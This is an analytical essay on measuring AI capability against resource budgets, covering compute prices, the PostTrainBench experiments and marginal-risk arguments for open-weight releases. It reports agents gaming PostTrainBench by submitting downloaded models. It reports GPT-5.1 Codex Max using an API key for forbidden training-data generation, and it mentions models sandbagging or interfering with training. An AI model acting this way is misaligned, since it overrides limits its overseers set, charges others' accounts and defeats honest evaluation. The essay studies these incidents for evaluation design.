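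If building a tool uses F units of a resource and each run uses u, a task that requires n runs needs a budget of at least F + n·u. Suppose Claude needs 200 tokens to sort one customer record itself, and 20,000 tokens to write and test a classifier that then runs on a laptop without Claude. Sorting directly uses fewer tokens when there are fewer than 100 records. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, Claude can sort 50 records but cannot build the classifier. With 30,000, it can sort 150 records itself, or build the classifier and sort as many as the laptop can process in the time available.

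A small increase in the budget can suddenly bring very large tasks within reach if it lets the model build a tool that takes few resources to run, so a task should state how many times the tool will run. The game programs in *AutoHarness* are an example, since they took many rounds of revision but then used almost no resources to run. Yang and colleagues give every problem its own token limit, which would miss this saving because a program written under one problem's limit could not reduce the tokens needed for the next.

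If the first builder publishes the tool, it belongs to the public stock from that date on, and everyone else can leave F out.

### When one built system builds another

When one tool helps to make the next, as with a classifier that picks training examples for a better one, the budget has to cover the whole chain. If every new system came with a fresh budget, total spending could far exceed the intended limit. For example, if each system builds two more and every system may spend b, the total after ten generations could reach 2,047 times b.

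The remedy is to charge all spending to the first budget. If the steps of a chain cost c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_k, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ b,

separately for each resource, and including failed attempts and systems that somebody later deletes. Elapsed time is the exception, because it runs on one clock from start to finish. Ten programs that run side by side for an hour use ten hours of compute and one hour of elapsed time.

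Alechina and Logan's work shows why this keeps the definition finite. They assume that every action uses up at least one common resource, such as time, that no action can produce. If each action takes at least one unit and the budget contains 1,000 units, no plan can have more than 1,000 steps. The assumption makes decidable some questions about what agents can achieve. Without it, agents may be able to keep producing what they need forever, and those questions become undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all of them. A chain of built systems meets the assumption because every step takes at least one processor operation. However, Alechina and Logan give each agent its own allotment, so a larger group can have more to use in total, whereas this definition gives no allotment to a system that a model has built.

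AI regulators face the same accounting problem when they want to know how much went into a model that already exists. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including abandoned branches. They worry most about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model V3 has a widely quoted budget of $6 million, but that figure leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model that the company distilled as part of making V3. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute also counts toward the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In the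 same way, if Claude trains a large teacher to train a small classifier, both count against b. If the teacher was already public on the date of S, only the resources needed to run it count.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and counts every computation that could have changed a given output, including those of any AI models that supplied the inputs, stopping where a human made a significant change. To measure constructive capability, this count needs two changes. It should exclude the training of M, because M already exists when the effort begins. It should also continue past human changes, or a user could reset the budget by rewriting a file halfway through. The user's time counts toward the labor entry.

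### Finnveden's proposal

In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, Lukas Finnveden proposed two definitions of capability that include a resource budget. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do any task it is capable of, provided they can check the result. A reader objected that nobody had defined "capable". Researchers often call a model capable of a task if quick fine-tuning gets it to do the task, which makes the hypothesis true by definition.

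Finnveden set different limits for what a model is "capable of" and what "you can get it to do." A model is "capable of X" if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, at most about 1,000. "You can get it to do X" if you could make it do X with a large budget for research and compute, perhaps 1% of what pretraining cost. The first definition does not work for a model that might deliberately interfere with its own training, so such a model counts as capable of X if it would do X whenever that served its goals.

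A developer might spend $100 million on pretraining a model. Fine-tuning it for $1,000 brings it to a 50% success rate on some task. Fine-tuning it on a larger dataset for $1 million, which is 1% of the pretraining cost, brings it to 95%. If the required success rate, p, is 0.9, the model counts as capable of the task with the $1 million budget but not with the $1,000 budget. If p is 0.5, it counts as capable with either. Two evaluators who use different budgets or values of p can therefore reach different answers without disagreeing about the model.

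In another of the reader's cases, the compute costs $1,000 both times, but better-chosen training data raises the success rate from 50% to 95%. A limit on the number of examples does not capture this difference. Finnveden partly deals with it by asking for a reasonable dataset, made by people who know how to do the task but do not tailor the data closely to the model.

That dataset is hypothetical, though, so nobody has to pay for it, and it may demonstrate something that none of the evaluators can do. This makes sense for Finnveden's purpose of finding out whether a model is hiding an ability it already has. A claim about what a clerk could do with Claude should assume only data that the clerk could obtain, and the budget should include the cost of obtaining it.

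The 1% budget is closer to C(M, b, S, p), but it also has drawbacks. Finnveden points out that it works for a few important capabilities but not for a thousand separate ones, which at 1% each would cost ten times as much as pretraining. One solution might be to make ten thorough attempts on randomly selected capabilities and hope that training the model not to sandbag on those carries over to the rest. Another drawback is that if the next model costs ten times as much to train, the limit rises tenfold, although the clerk has no more money than before. Percentages are better suited to rules for developers. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The $1 million of fine-tuning in the reader's case would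 probably be far below that threshold.

### A definition for test-time compute

Yang and colleagues study what a model gains from extra computation while it answers, with no further training. They measure

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B),

the expected success rate of model M when it follows procedure π. D is the range of tasks, I is the information the model can see, E is the environment, H is the harness and B is the budget. For mathematics and programming, a single attempt may use up to 131,072 tokens, and for a task with apps or a command line up to 393,216. The other procedures get two or four times as much. All calls to the model count, including those in which it criticises or chooses among its own answers. Many earlier studies left such calls out, which made the methods that rely on them look cheaper than they were.

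A task belongs to C(M, b, S, p) if at least one permitted procedure within budget b succeeds on it at a rate of p or higher. Each measured value of A is therefore a lower bound on the best success rate achievable within that budget. A value of at least p proves that the task is in the set, but a lower value rules out only the procedure tested. Arguing that no other procedure would do better requires a separate estimate of the most the model could build.

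Listing the environment separately was useful. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of the 100 programming problems. With numpy, a free and widely used numerical library, added to the environment, the same programs solved 99. Any realistic public stock includes numpy, so 99 is the right figure for a claim about what users can do.

The budget is narrower than b because it covers only one frozen model answering one problem, and leaves out fine-tuning, data collection and advice. Yang and colleagues report both the limit and the amount a model actually used, since many runs stop early. A claim that a model can't solve a problem has to state the limit, but the amount used shows whether the limit had any effect. If a model gave up after using a tenth of its tokens, its failure is weak evidence of what it could have done with the rest.

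### Which limits are usable

A resource limit is useful only if it is finite, testers can record how much is used during a test, and nobody can get around it by shifting the work elsewhere. "Reasonable effort" does not meet these conditions. Limits on the usual resources work better, but each leaves something unrestricted that another must restrict.

**Compute** is easy to record on the testers' own machines but hard to record when the model sends work to an outside service, which may not reveal how much computing it did. Casper and colleagues point out that the bill still shows exactly how much money was spent. They also note that a project can trade one for the other, since machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. They therefore recommend separate limits on compute and money.

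Tokens are the easiest thing to count, and they work well as a measure when a model solves a problem by itself. But when a model builds something, a token count can miss most of the computing used. A fifty-line script takes a few hundred tokens to write and may then occupy a processor for a month. A token from a large model also takes far more computing than a token from a small one. A token limit therefore needs a compute limit beside it.

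**Elapsed time** is easy to measure, and nobody can make more of it. But someone with a thousand machines can do a great deal in an hour, so a deadline limits the work only if compute is limited too. A deadline is most useful where waiting is unavoidable, as when a model has to send out a questionnaire and collect the answers.

**Data** is easy to count, but the number of examples is a poor measure of their value. Some tasks need a few dozen examples and others need thousands, and a small, well-chosen set may beat a large one. Making the examples can also draw on other parts of the budget, such as labor if experts write them or compute if another model generates them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU's rules for adding up training compute include the generation of synthetic data. A record of a test should likewise state where the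 examples came from and what resources went into making them.

A budget for **labor** needs to specify both hours and skill level, since an hour with a statistician helps the clerk more than an hour with another clerk. Labor is also easy to overlook. Casper and colleagues don't count human labor as part of development, so an inability claim based on their rules would miss a month of expert advice. Work done before the test is the hardest to trace. Any weeks that specialists spent on the model's prompt belong in b, unless the prompt was already public on the date of S. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues want from developers would help. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, the open resources it used, the amount spent and the reasons for any estimate.

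**Access** has no natural unit, so a budget has to list permissions, such as which websites the model may visit, which accounts it may use and whether anyone can change its parameters. Testers can use network logs to check whether a test kept to the list. The list should name what is allowed, because a list of what is forbidden will always miss something. One broad permission can undo the other limits. For example, a model with open access to the internet might find free computing time or a stranger willing to do the work. Missing access can also make the rest of a budget useless. A user with $1 million but no way to change the model's parameters cannot do the fine-tuning in the reader's example, unless the developer sells it as a service.

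## Converting compute, data, labor and access into money

If the developer does sell fine-tuning as a service, the missing permission has a price, and an evaluator can count it in dollars. Many entries in a budget convert the same way. Suppose that someone uses an amount x₁ of one resource, x₂ of another and so on, and that a unit of each costs v₁, v₂ and so on. A money limit of m then allows every combination for which

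v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ ≤ m.

Prices make it possible to rank budgets that could not otherwise be ranked. If computing costs $3 an hour and a statistician's advice costs $100 an hour, ten hours of computing and one hour of advice come to $130, while one hour of computing and ten hours of advice come to $1,003.

A money limit also fits how most people and organisations work, since they have a sum to spend and can choose how to divide it. An evaluator who separately allows ten hours of computing and ten hours of advice will miss what someone who needs no advice could do by spending everything on computing. Under a money limit m, the set of tasks a model can get done includes everything in C(M, b, S, p) for every budget b that costs no more than m, so a claim that the model can't do a task has to hold for every way of dividing the money.

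Expressing resources in dollars lets developers compare threat models. If a task costs $40 by one route and $4,000 by another, a developer can compare both figures with what the people in each threat model could spend.

### Prices in late 2026

**Compute** is usually measured in hours on one H100, a GPU chip that Nvidia released in 2022 for training and running AI models. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, $1,000 rents one H100 for about 15 days.

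These prices can change within weeks. The rental price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The newer H200 and B200 cost $4.56 and $6.75 an hour.

**Model tokens.** Developers charge by the token for using their models through an API. Tunguz reports in *model release exhaustion* that a million tokens from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $20 in August 2026, averaged over input and output. The six models that handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, averaged $0.50 per million tokens and delivered about 77% of the best available performance. The 20,000 tokens needed to write and test a small classifier would therefore cost 40 cents with Fable 5, or one cent at the average price of the six models.

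Running an open-weight model on rented chips can be cheaper still. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the cost at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. If they are idle half the time, the cost per token roughly doubles.

**Labor.** An evaluator multiplies hours by an hourly rate, using a separate rate for each skill. At $100 an hour, one hour of a statistician's time costs as much as 36 hours on an H100. A clerk who works on the project in the evenings pays nothing for that time, so the evaluator can either price it at what the clerk would have to pay someone equally skilled or leave it in hours.

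**Data.** A finished dataset costs whatever the seller charges. The cost of labelling depends on the number of records, the time each takes, the hourly rate and how many people label each record. If 2,000 customer records take 30 seconds each and labellers earn $20 an hour, one label per record costs about $333, and three (to catch mistakes) cost $1,000. A model that used 500 tokens per record would label all 2,000 for between 50 cents and $20 at Tunguz's prices. Its labels may be worse, and checking them may then use up some of the saving.

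**Access** has a price only where somebody sells it, as with a subscription, a licence or the fine-tuning service.

### The cost of one run

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 to improve a small model's score on a test. In a run that they trace step by step, Claude Opus 4.5, working through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had to post-train the base version of Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters. The test was HumanEval, in which a model completes short Python functions from written descriptions.

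Claude first tried the untrained Gemma on 20 problems, and Gemma solved none. Claude then searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a training script, and added a filter that removed any exercise containing a function from the test. The first training attempt used 203,178 examples and would have taken almost 15 hours. It timed out after about 5 hours 43 minutes, 38% of the way through.

With just under four hours left, Claude cut the training set to 20,000 examples and increased the number Gemma processed at once. This time the training finished, but the new model could not load because a configuration file was missing. After Claude downloaded the file, the trained Gemma solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

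The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes. Rank and colleagues assume a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, which gives:

- API fees for Claude: $4.62
- one H100 for 9 hours 20 minutes: $23.33 to $28.00
- total: $27.95 to $32.62

At the two October prices for an H100, the total would be about $30 or $38.

The attempt that timed out accounts for roughly 60% of the rental, or $14 to $17. The total therefore includes the cost of Claude's mistake, and someone who already had the final script could repeat the result for much less.

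The total leaves out runs that went worse. Rank and colleagues tested each agent on 28 combinations of a base model and a test. Claude Opus 4.5's API fees for a full set were about $420, or $15 per combination, which is over three times the fees in the traced run. The four base models it trained averaged 29.3% on HumanEval, so 37.3% was above average. If one attempt in three did this well, a 90% chance of at least one such result would take six attempts, costing about $180.

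It also leaves out both the money Google spent training Gemma and the work of the people who wrote the programming exercises and put them online for free. If Gemma and the exercises were public on the date of S, neither of these counts against the budget.

The run's cost also leaves out human setup. Before the run, Rank and colleagues wrote the instructions and the scoring script, connected Claude to the chip and the internet, and supplied a timer. Two hours of such work at $100 an hour would cost more than six times as much as the run. But the same setup can serve many runs, so its cost per run falls as the number of runs grows.

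Another agent might have done the job for less. A full set of 28 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost under $35 in API fees, and its average score was somewhat higher than Claude Opus 4.5's. Qwen3 Max was the most expensive at about $910, and the models it trained were on average no better than untrained ones. The price of a single run is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum cost of the same result.

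### How fast prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. They found that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For instance, in January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

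The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something no competitor offers yet.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They also find large differences between levels. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest scores and only 1.7 for those with the lowest. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which have little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*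 (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.22, but gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 and warns that the estimate rests on a few open models over a short period.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu's index tracks the price of tokens across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye track the price of answers from the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and Zhu says those data cannot test Epoch AI's result.

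For a claim that a model can't do a task within a budget, the cheapest route matters more than the average market price, because anyone who wants to do the task can choose the cheapest route. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, then t years after the test, a limit of m dollars covers anything that would have cost up to m·gᵗ dollars on the test date.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What $1,000 covers a year later, at the prices of the test date |
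|---|---|---|
| Zhu, whole market, per token | 1.7 times | $1,700 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the best price for their score | 5 to 10 times | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest way to reach a score | 13 times | $13,000 |

Suppose testers find that a task costs $20,000 and conclude that users with $1,000 cannot do it. If the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year, those users will be able to afford the task after about 14 months. If it falls by a factor of 5 each year, they will be able to afford it after 22 months, and at Zhu's rate after almost six years.

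The fall in price may slow down, for several reasons. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that much of the fall comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and that below some size a model is probably too small to be a good general agent. Models trained this way also tend to do better on tests than in other work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article adds that real projects need retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expects the price of these to fall much more slowly.

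The effect of falling token prices on a run's cost depends on its mix of resources. Tokens made up only about 15% of the traced run's cost, so if they became 13 times cheaper and an H100 still cost $2.74 an hour, the total would fall from about $30 to $26. Chip rental prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

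A larger saving would require training methods that need less chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an improvement in training algorithms of about 3 times a year. With a third of the chip time and the cheaper tokens, the run would cost about $9. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher rate when the goal is to match what earlier models could do. One participant in the discussion thought that a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year was reasonable, if slightly high.

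How much a budget buys also depends on which models it can be spent on. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the rest of the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A budget that pays only for tokens from M therefore buys little more after a year, while a budget that also lets M pass work to newer and cheaper models can buy much more. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on a test rises by 3 to 18 times a year, so testers who always want the newest models pay more each year.

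A money limit needs a date because prices change. It also helps to state how much of each resource the money buys, as in "$1,000 at mid-October 2026 prices, or 365 hours on an H100", so that readers can still interpret the limit later.

### What money cannot buy

Some work takes a certain time whatever anyone pays. If a project has s hours of steps that must follow one another and w hours of work that n machines can share equally, it takes at least

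s + w/n

hours. More machines reduce only w/n. Claude's 15-hour training attempt was mostly work of this kind, and eight H100s could ideally have finished it in under two hours for the same $40 or so. But a questionnaire that people have two weeks to answer takes two weeks. Learning from results also takes time, because Claude could have tried several settings side by side but could not have used the outcome of one attempt before it had finished. When Rank and colleagues allowed only one hour, the agents' average scores reached 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving for about five hours and then levelled off.

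Some owners of data and materials will not sell them. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* appears under a headline about biotech companies that do not want to give Anthropic their drug data, although Anthropic can afford to pay for it. A museum with the only sample of a meteorite may refuse every offer.

Other owners give access only to certain people. An archive might open individual census records only to approved researchers at recognised institutions. A graduate student with $100 could then get records that a clerk with $10,000 could not. The clerk could perhaps qualify by taking a research job, but that would take months, and the fee for the data would be minor by comparison.

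An evaluator should price a skill learned by practice at an hourly rate only if the people in the threat model could hire someone who has it. Someone who wants music at a wedding can hire a violinist, but a person who has to play the violin personally needs years of practice, even with paid lessons. Users also have to learn the skill themselves if they can't let anyone else see the work, or if no skilled person will agree to do it.

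Even things with a market price do not cost everyone the same. Large customers negotiate discounts that, as Zhu notes, are not public. Buyers in China face export restrictions on advanced chips. IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the black-market price of restricted Nvidia chips there more than doubled in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. So some buyers there get restricted chips, but no public index covers the prices they pay.

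Sometimes no more compute is available at the posted price. SemiAnalysis reports that every type of GPU was sold out for short-notice rental in early 2026. The Information has reported the opposite, a sudden surplus with unsold servers and falling rental prices. A $10,000 compute budget buys much less during a shortage if the user has no contract.

People may also use computing that somebody else pays for. A student may have free time on a university cluster, and a thief may use another person's account. One of the agents in PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, did something similar. Rank and colleagues had given it a key to OpenAI's API for the scoring script only. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues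 think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. The key's owner got the bill, so a limit on the agent's own money would not have stopped it.

One remedy is to count every resource at its market price, whoever pays for it. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, a student with $100 in cash and 1,000 free H100 hours has a budget of $2,840. But this overstates what the student can do, because they can't use the free hours to pay a statistician. Recording the $100 and the 1,000 hours separately is more accurate.

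### Money alone or money with caps

An evaluator can set a money limit alone, or add separate caps on whatever the people in the threat model cannot buy. Suppose the task is to obtain a 4-billion-parameter model that solves at least 35% of HumanEval for no more than $50. Under the money limit alone, Claude could repeat the traced run, or rent eight chips and finish sooner. It could also download, for free, the version of Gemma that Google trained to follow instructions. Official versions of the four base models average 71.5% on this test. Rank and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can do the training, so they counted such downloads as cheating. They also capped the time and the number of chips, but not API fees.

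Adding a cap on a resource such as expert help can only shrink the set of tasks that can be done within a budget. A claim that a model can't do a task is therefore stronger when money is the only limit, and a developer who can defend that claim doesn't need caps. For many tasks nobody can defend it, because the money could buy the answer from an expert. Capping expert help at ten hours makes the result depend much more on the model.

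Each cap also rests on an assumption about what people can access, which may be wrong. A budget that excludes patient records suits a bank clerk but not a hospital clerk, who may have access to them. Capping every resource would also bring back the original problem of a list of limits that nobody can rank.

An evaluator can decide which resources need a cap by asking whether ten times the money would get the user more of the resource before the deadline. Money can usually buy more model tokens, so a dollar limit is enough for them. It can't buy more time for a questionnaire that takes two weeks, or access to census records that only approved researchers may see, so time and access need their own caps. Rented chips can move between these groups within months. In early 2026, a claim about a user without a rental contract would have needed a cap on chip-hours as well as a dollar limit.

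## Counting the models, data and tools that are already public

Rank and colleagues counted downloading a finished model as cheating in PostTrainBench, but two agents did it. In an early version of the experiment, with simpler instructions, Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the base one. Later, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly tried to train the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and got only garbage output. It then submitted the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and explained the substitution in a comment in its script. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating, and gave any run it flagged the base model's score.

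This rule makes sense in a test of training skill, but a clerk who needs a small model for writing Python would be happy with Alibaba's version. On average, the official versions scored more than twice as high as the best agent's models. An evaluator who wants to know what people can do with Kimi K2.5 would count its submission as a success.

In *ImportAI 449*, Clark lists Claude's download among the agents' attempts to game the benchmark. Clark also expects that within two years models will be able to take an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it for the task by themselves. Finding the right model is part of that work, and nearly all of it when a finished model already exists.

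### Free, charged or excluded

An evaluator can treat public resources as free, count the cost of finding, running and adapting them, or exclude them. Suppose the task is again to obtain a 4-billion-parameter model that solves at least 35% of HumanEval. Google's official version of Gemma very probably reaches that score. If Claude uses 50,000 tokens to find it and set it up, and an hour on an H100 to test it, the tokens cost $1 at the August price of Claude Fable 5 and the H100 time costs $2.74.

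| Treatment of public resources | What the result shows | Cost of the Gemma task |
|---|---|---|
| Free | What people could do if they already had every public resource set up and working | $0 |
| Charged for finding, running and adapting | What people could get done within a budget, starting on the date of S | About $4 |
| Official version excluded | What the agent can train for itself from a public base model | About $30, as in the traced run |

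C(M, b, S, p) counts finding, running and adapting public resources against the budget, but not the work that went into making them. The saving can be large. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours. At $2.74 an hour, someone who downloads the result would save $2,740 for every thousand hours.

Finding the right resource can take work. AlphaFold3 is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and many companies have claimed that their own models match or beat it. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that many of these models did worse in independent tests than their makers had claimed. A biologist would therefore have to test several before relying on one, which takes time and compute.

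Counting every public resource as zero is a quick way to get a cautious estimate of the total resources a task requires. If a task exceeds the budget even then, it also exceeds the budget when public resources are counted above zero. The drawback is that many tasks will look easier than they are, especially for people with little technical skill.

Excluding public resources makes sense for research on what a model can build by itself and for a few real settings, such as a ship's computer with no internet connection. But evaluators can never exclude everything, because a model's parameters already contain public material. Claude, for example, recovered the labels of two well-known datasets from memory. PostTrainBench excluded very little. Its agents started from a public base model, used free software and took training data from the web. They could also download and run other finished models,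 but not train or submit them.

A capable model can also rebuild a tool that an evaluator has excluded. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a general-purpose OpenAI model that excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology. Excluding a tool only means that such a model must use more of its resource budget, because it has to rebuild the tool instead of downloading it. An evaluator who excludes a tool should therefore also decide whether the model may read the paper that describes it.

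### What a model adds to the public stock

A clerk who gets the official Gemma with Claude's help could probably have downloaded it without Claude. To separate the two cases, let C(∅, b, S, p) be the set of tasks that people can get done with the same budget and public stock but without M. The model then adds

D(M, b, S, p) = C(M, b, S, p) \ C(∅, b, S, p),

which means the tasks in the first set that are not in the second. C(M, b, S, p) is the total capability and D is the marginal capability. People can always ignore M, so having it never removes a task. If M is itself an open-weight model, S has to be the stock just before its release, since otherwise people "without" M could simply download it and D would be empty.

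The difference M makes depends heavily on the budget. Suppose sorting a company's customer records costs $900 without M, mostly for a statistician's time, and $40 with M. Someone with $20 can't do it either way. Someone with $100 can do it only with M. Someone with $1,000 can do it either way, although M saves them $860. An evaluator who tests only a large budget could conclude that M makes no difference, so it helps to also report the lowest known cost with and without the model.

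Developers and defenders need different figures. For example, suppose a museum runs a contest for translating a letter into Greek and wants only human translations, while a developer is deciding whether to release a new translation model. If contestants can already get a good translation from free software, holding the new model back will not protect the contest, so the developer has a reason to look at D. The museum needs to know the total because it has to cope with whatever contestants can produce, whichever program they use.

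The number of tasks people can do with M can rise while the number M adds falls. Suppose people can do 60 out of 100 tasks with the public stock alone and 75 when they also have M. Another company then releases a strong open-weight model, which raises those counts to 80 and 82. People who have M can now do seven more tasks than before, but M adds only two tasks instead of 15.

### The marginal-risk argument

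Developers often defend a release with this kind of comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. The framework would therefore require the most testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

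Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with other open and closed models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). According to the summary on Papernotes, the fine-tuned models did not outperform OpenAI's closed model o3 or substantially advance what open models could do.

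The comparison with other open models is more useful than the one with closed models. A closed model counts as publicly available only in the form its developer sells, including any filters. If o3 could do a task but its public version refused, people could not use o3 for it, so an open model that did the task would add something new.

The total capability available to the public can be high even when a new model adds little to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one of the company's biology tests, and that other leading open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss may have added little, but anyone defending against misuse still had to plan for models that scored nearly as well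 as experts on that test.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because it is easier than measuring total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability. They object to one baseline, a competitor's model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It could do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

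To use this baseline, a company has to know what another developer's model can do, which is hard to determine even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that overestimates a competitor's model will underestimate what its own model adds.

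Users also have to know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is always the case. Someone may know only the most famous chatbot, and moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult. Treating public resources as free ignores the costs of finding and running them, which makes the baseline look stronger than it is and the new model's contribution look smaller. A developer who wants to be cautious in claiming that a model adds little should therefore include realistic costs for the alternatives. In the customer-records example, the $900 includes the time it takes to find a good program and learn to use it, and leaving out that time could hide most of the difference.

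Williams and colleagues also warn that models that evaluators judge safe individually can be riskier in combination. Risk can grow even when no new task becomes possible. For example, if one chatbot gives bad health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will expose more people to such advice.

Meta's framework compared a model with everything else available. A model passed the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". This is close to testing whether the task belongs to D. But if two companies release equally capable models in the same week, neither model is necessary, so each company can say that its own changed nothing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become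 ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

### How small increments add up

Once an open-weight model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Let N(S) be the number of tasks that people can get done with stock S and a fixed budget, and let dᵢ be the number added by the i-th release after some starting date. If nothing else changes, then after k releases

N(S_k) = N(S₀) + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k.

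Suppose people can do 60 tasks on the starting date, and a rule bars any release from adding more than five. If each release adds three, they all comply, but after ten releases people can do 90 tasks. If the rule instead allowed each release to increase risk by 5% over the previous level, fifteen releases could more than double the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason and rejects judging each open release against the one before.

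The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem and proposes setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring any increments. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might include only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about baselines.

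A fixed baseline has a drawback too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids this but allows what the forum calls "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the whole idea as another excuse to keep building dangerous systems.

That goes too far, because a developer deciding about one model does need to know what that model changes. But the developer can use more than one baseline. For the tenth release in the example, it could report that people could do 60 tasks on the starting date, 87 just before the release and 90 after it. Readers could then see that the new model added 3 tasks and that the total has risen by 30 since the starting date. Someone still has to decide what to do when the total becomes too high, and a single developer usually can't bring it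 down.

### A general model working with specialised ones

When a model uses public tools, it can be hard to decide which system has the capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. One laboratory experiment tested small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, and found evidence of binding for all five targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised biology models then supplied the sequences and selected which candidates to test. About 11% of the tested designs bound to their targets, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

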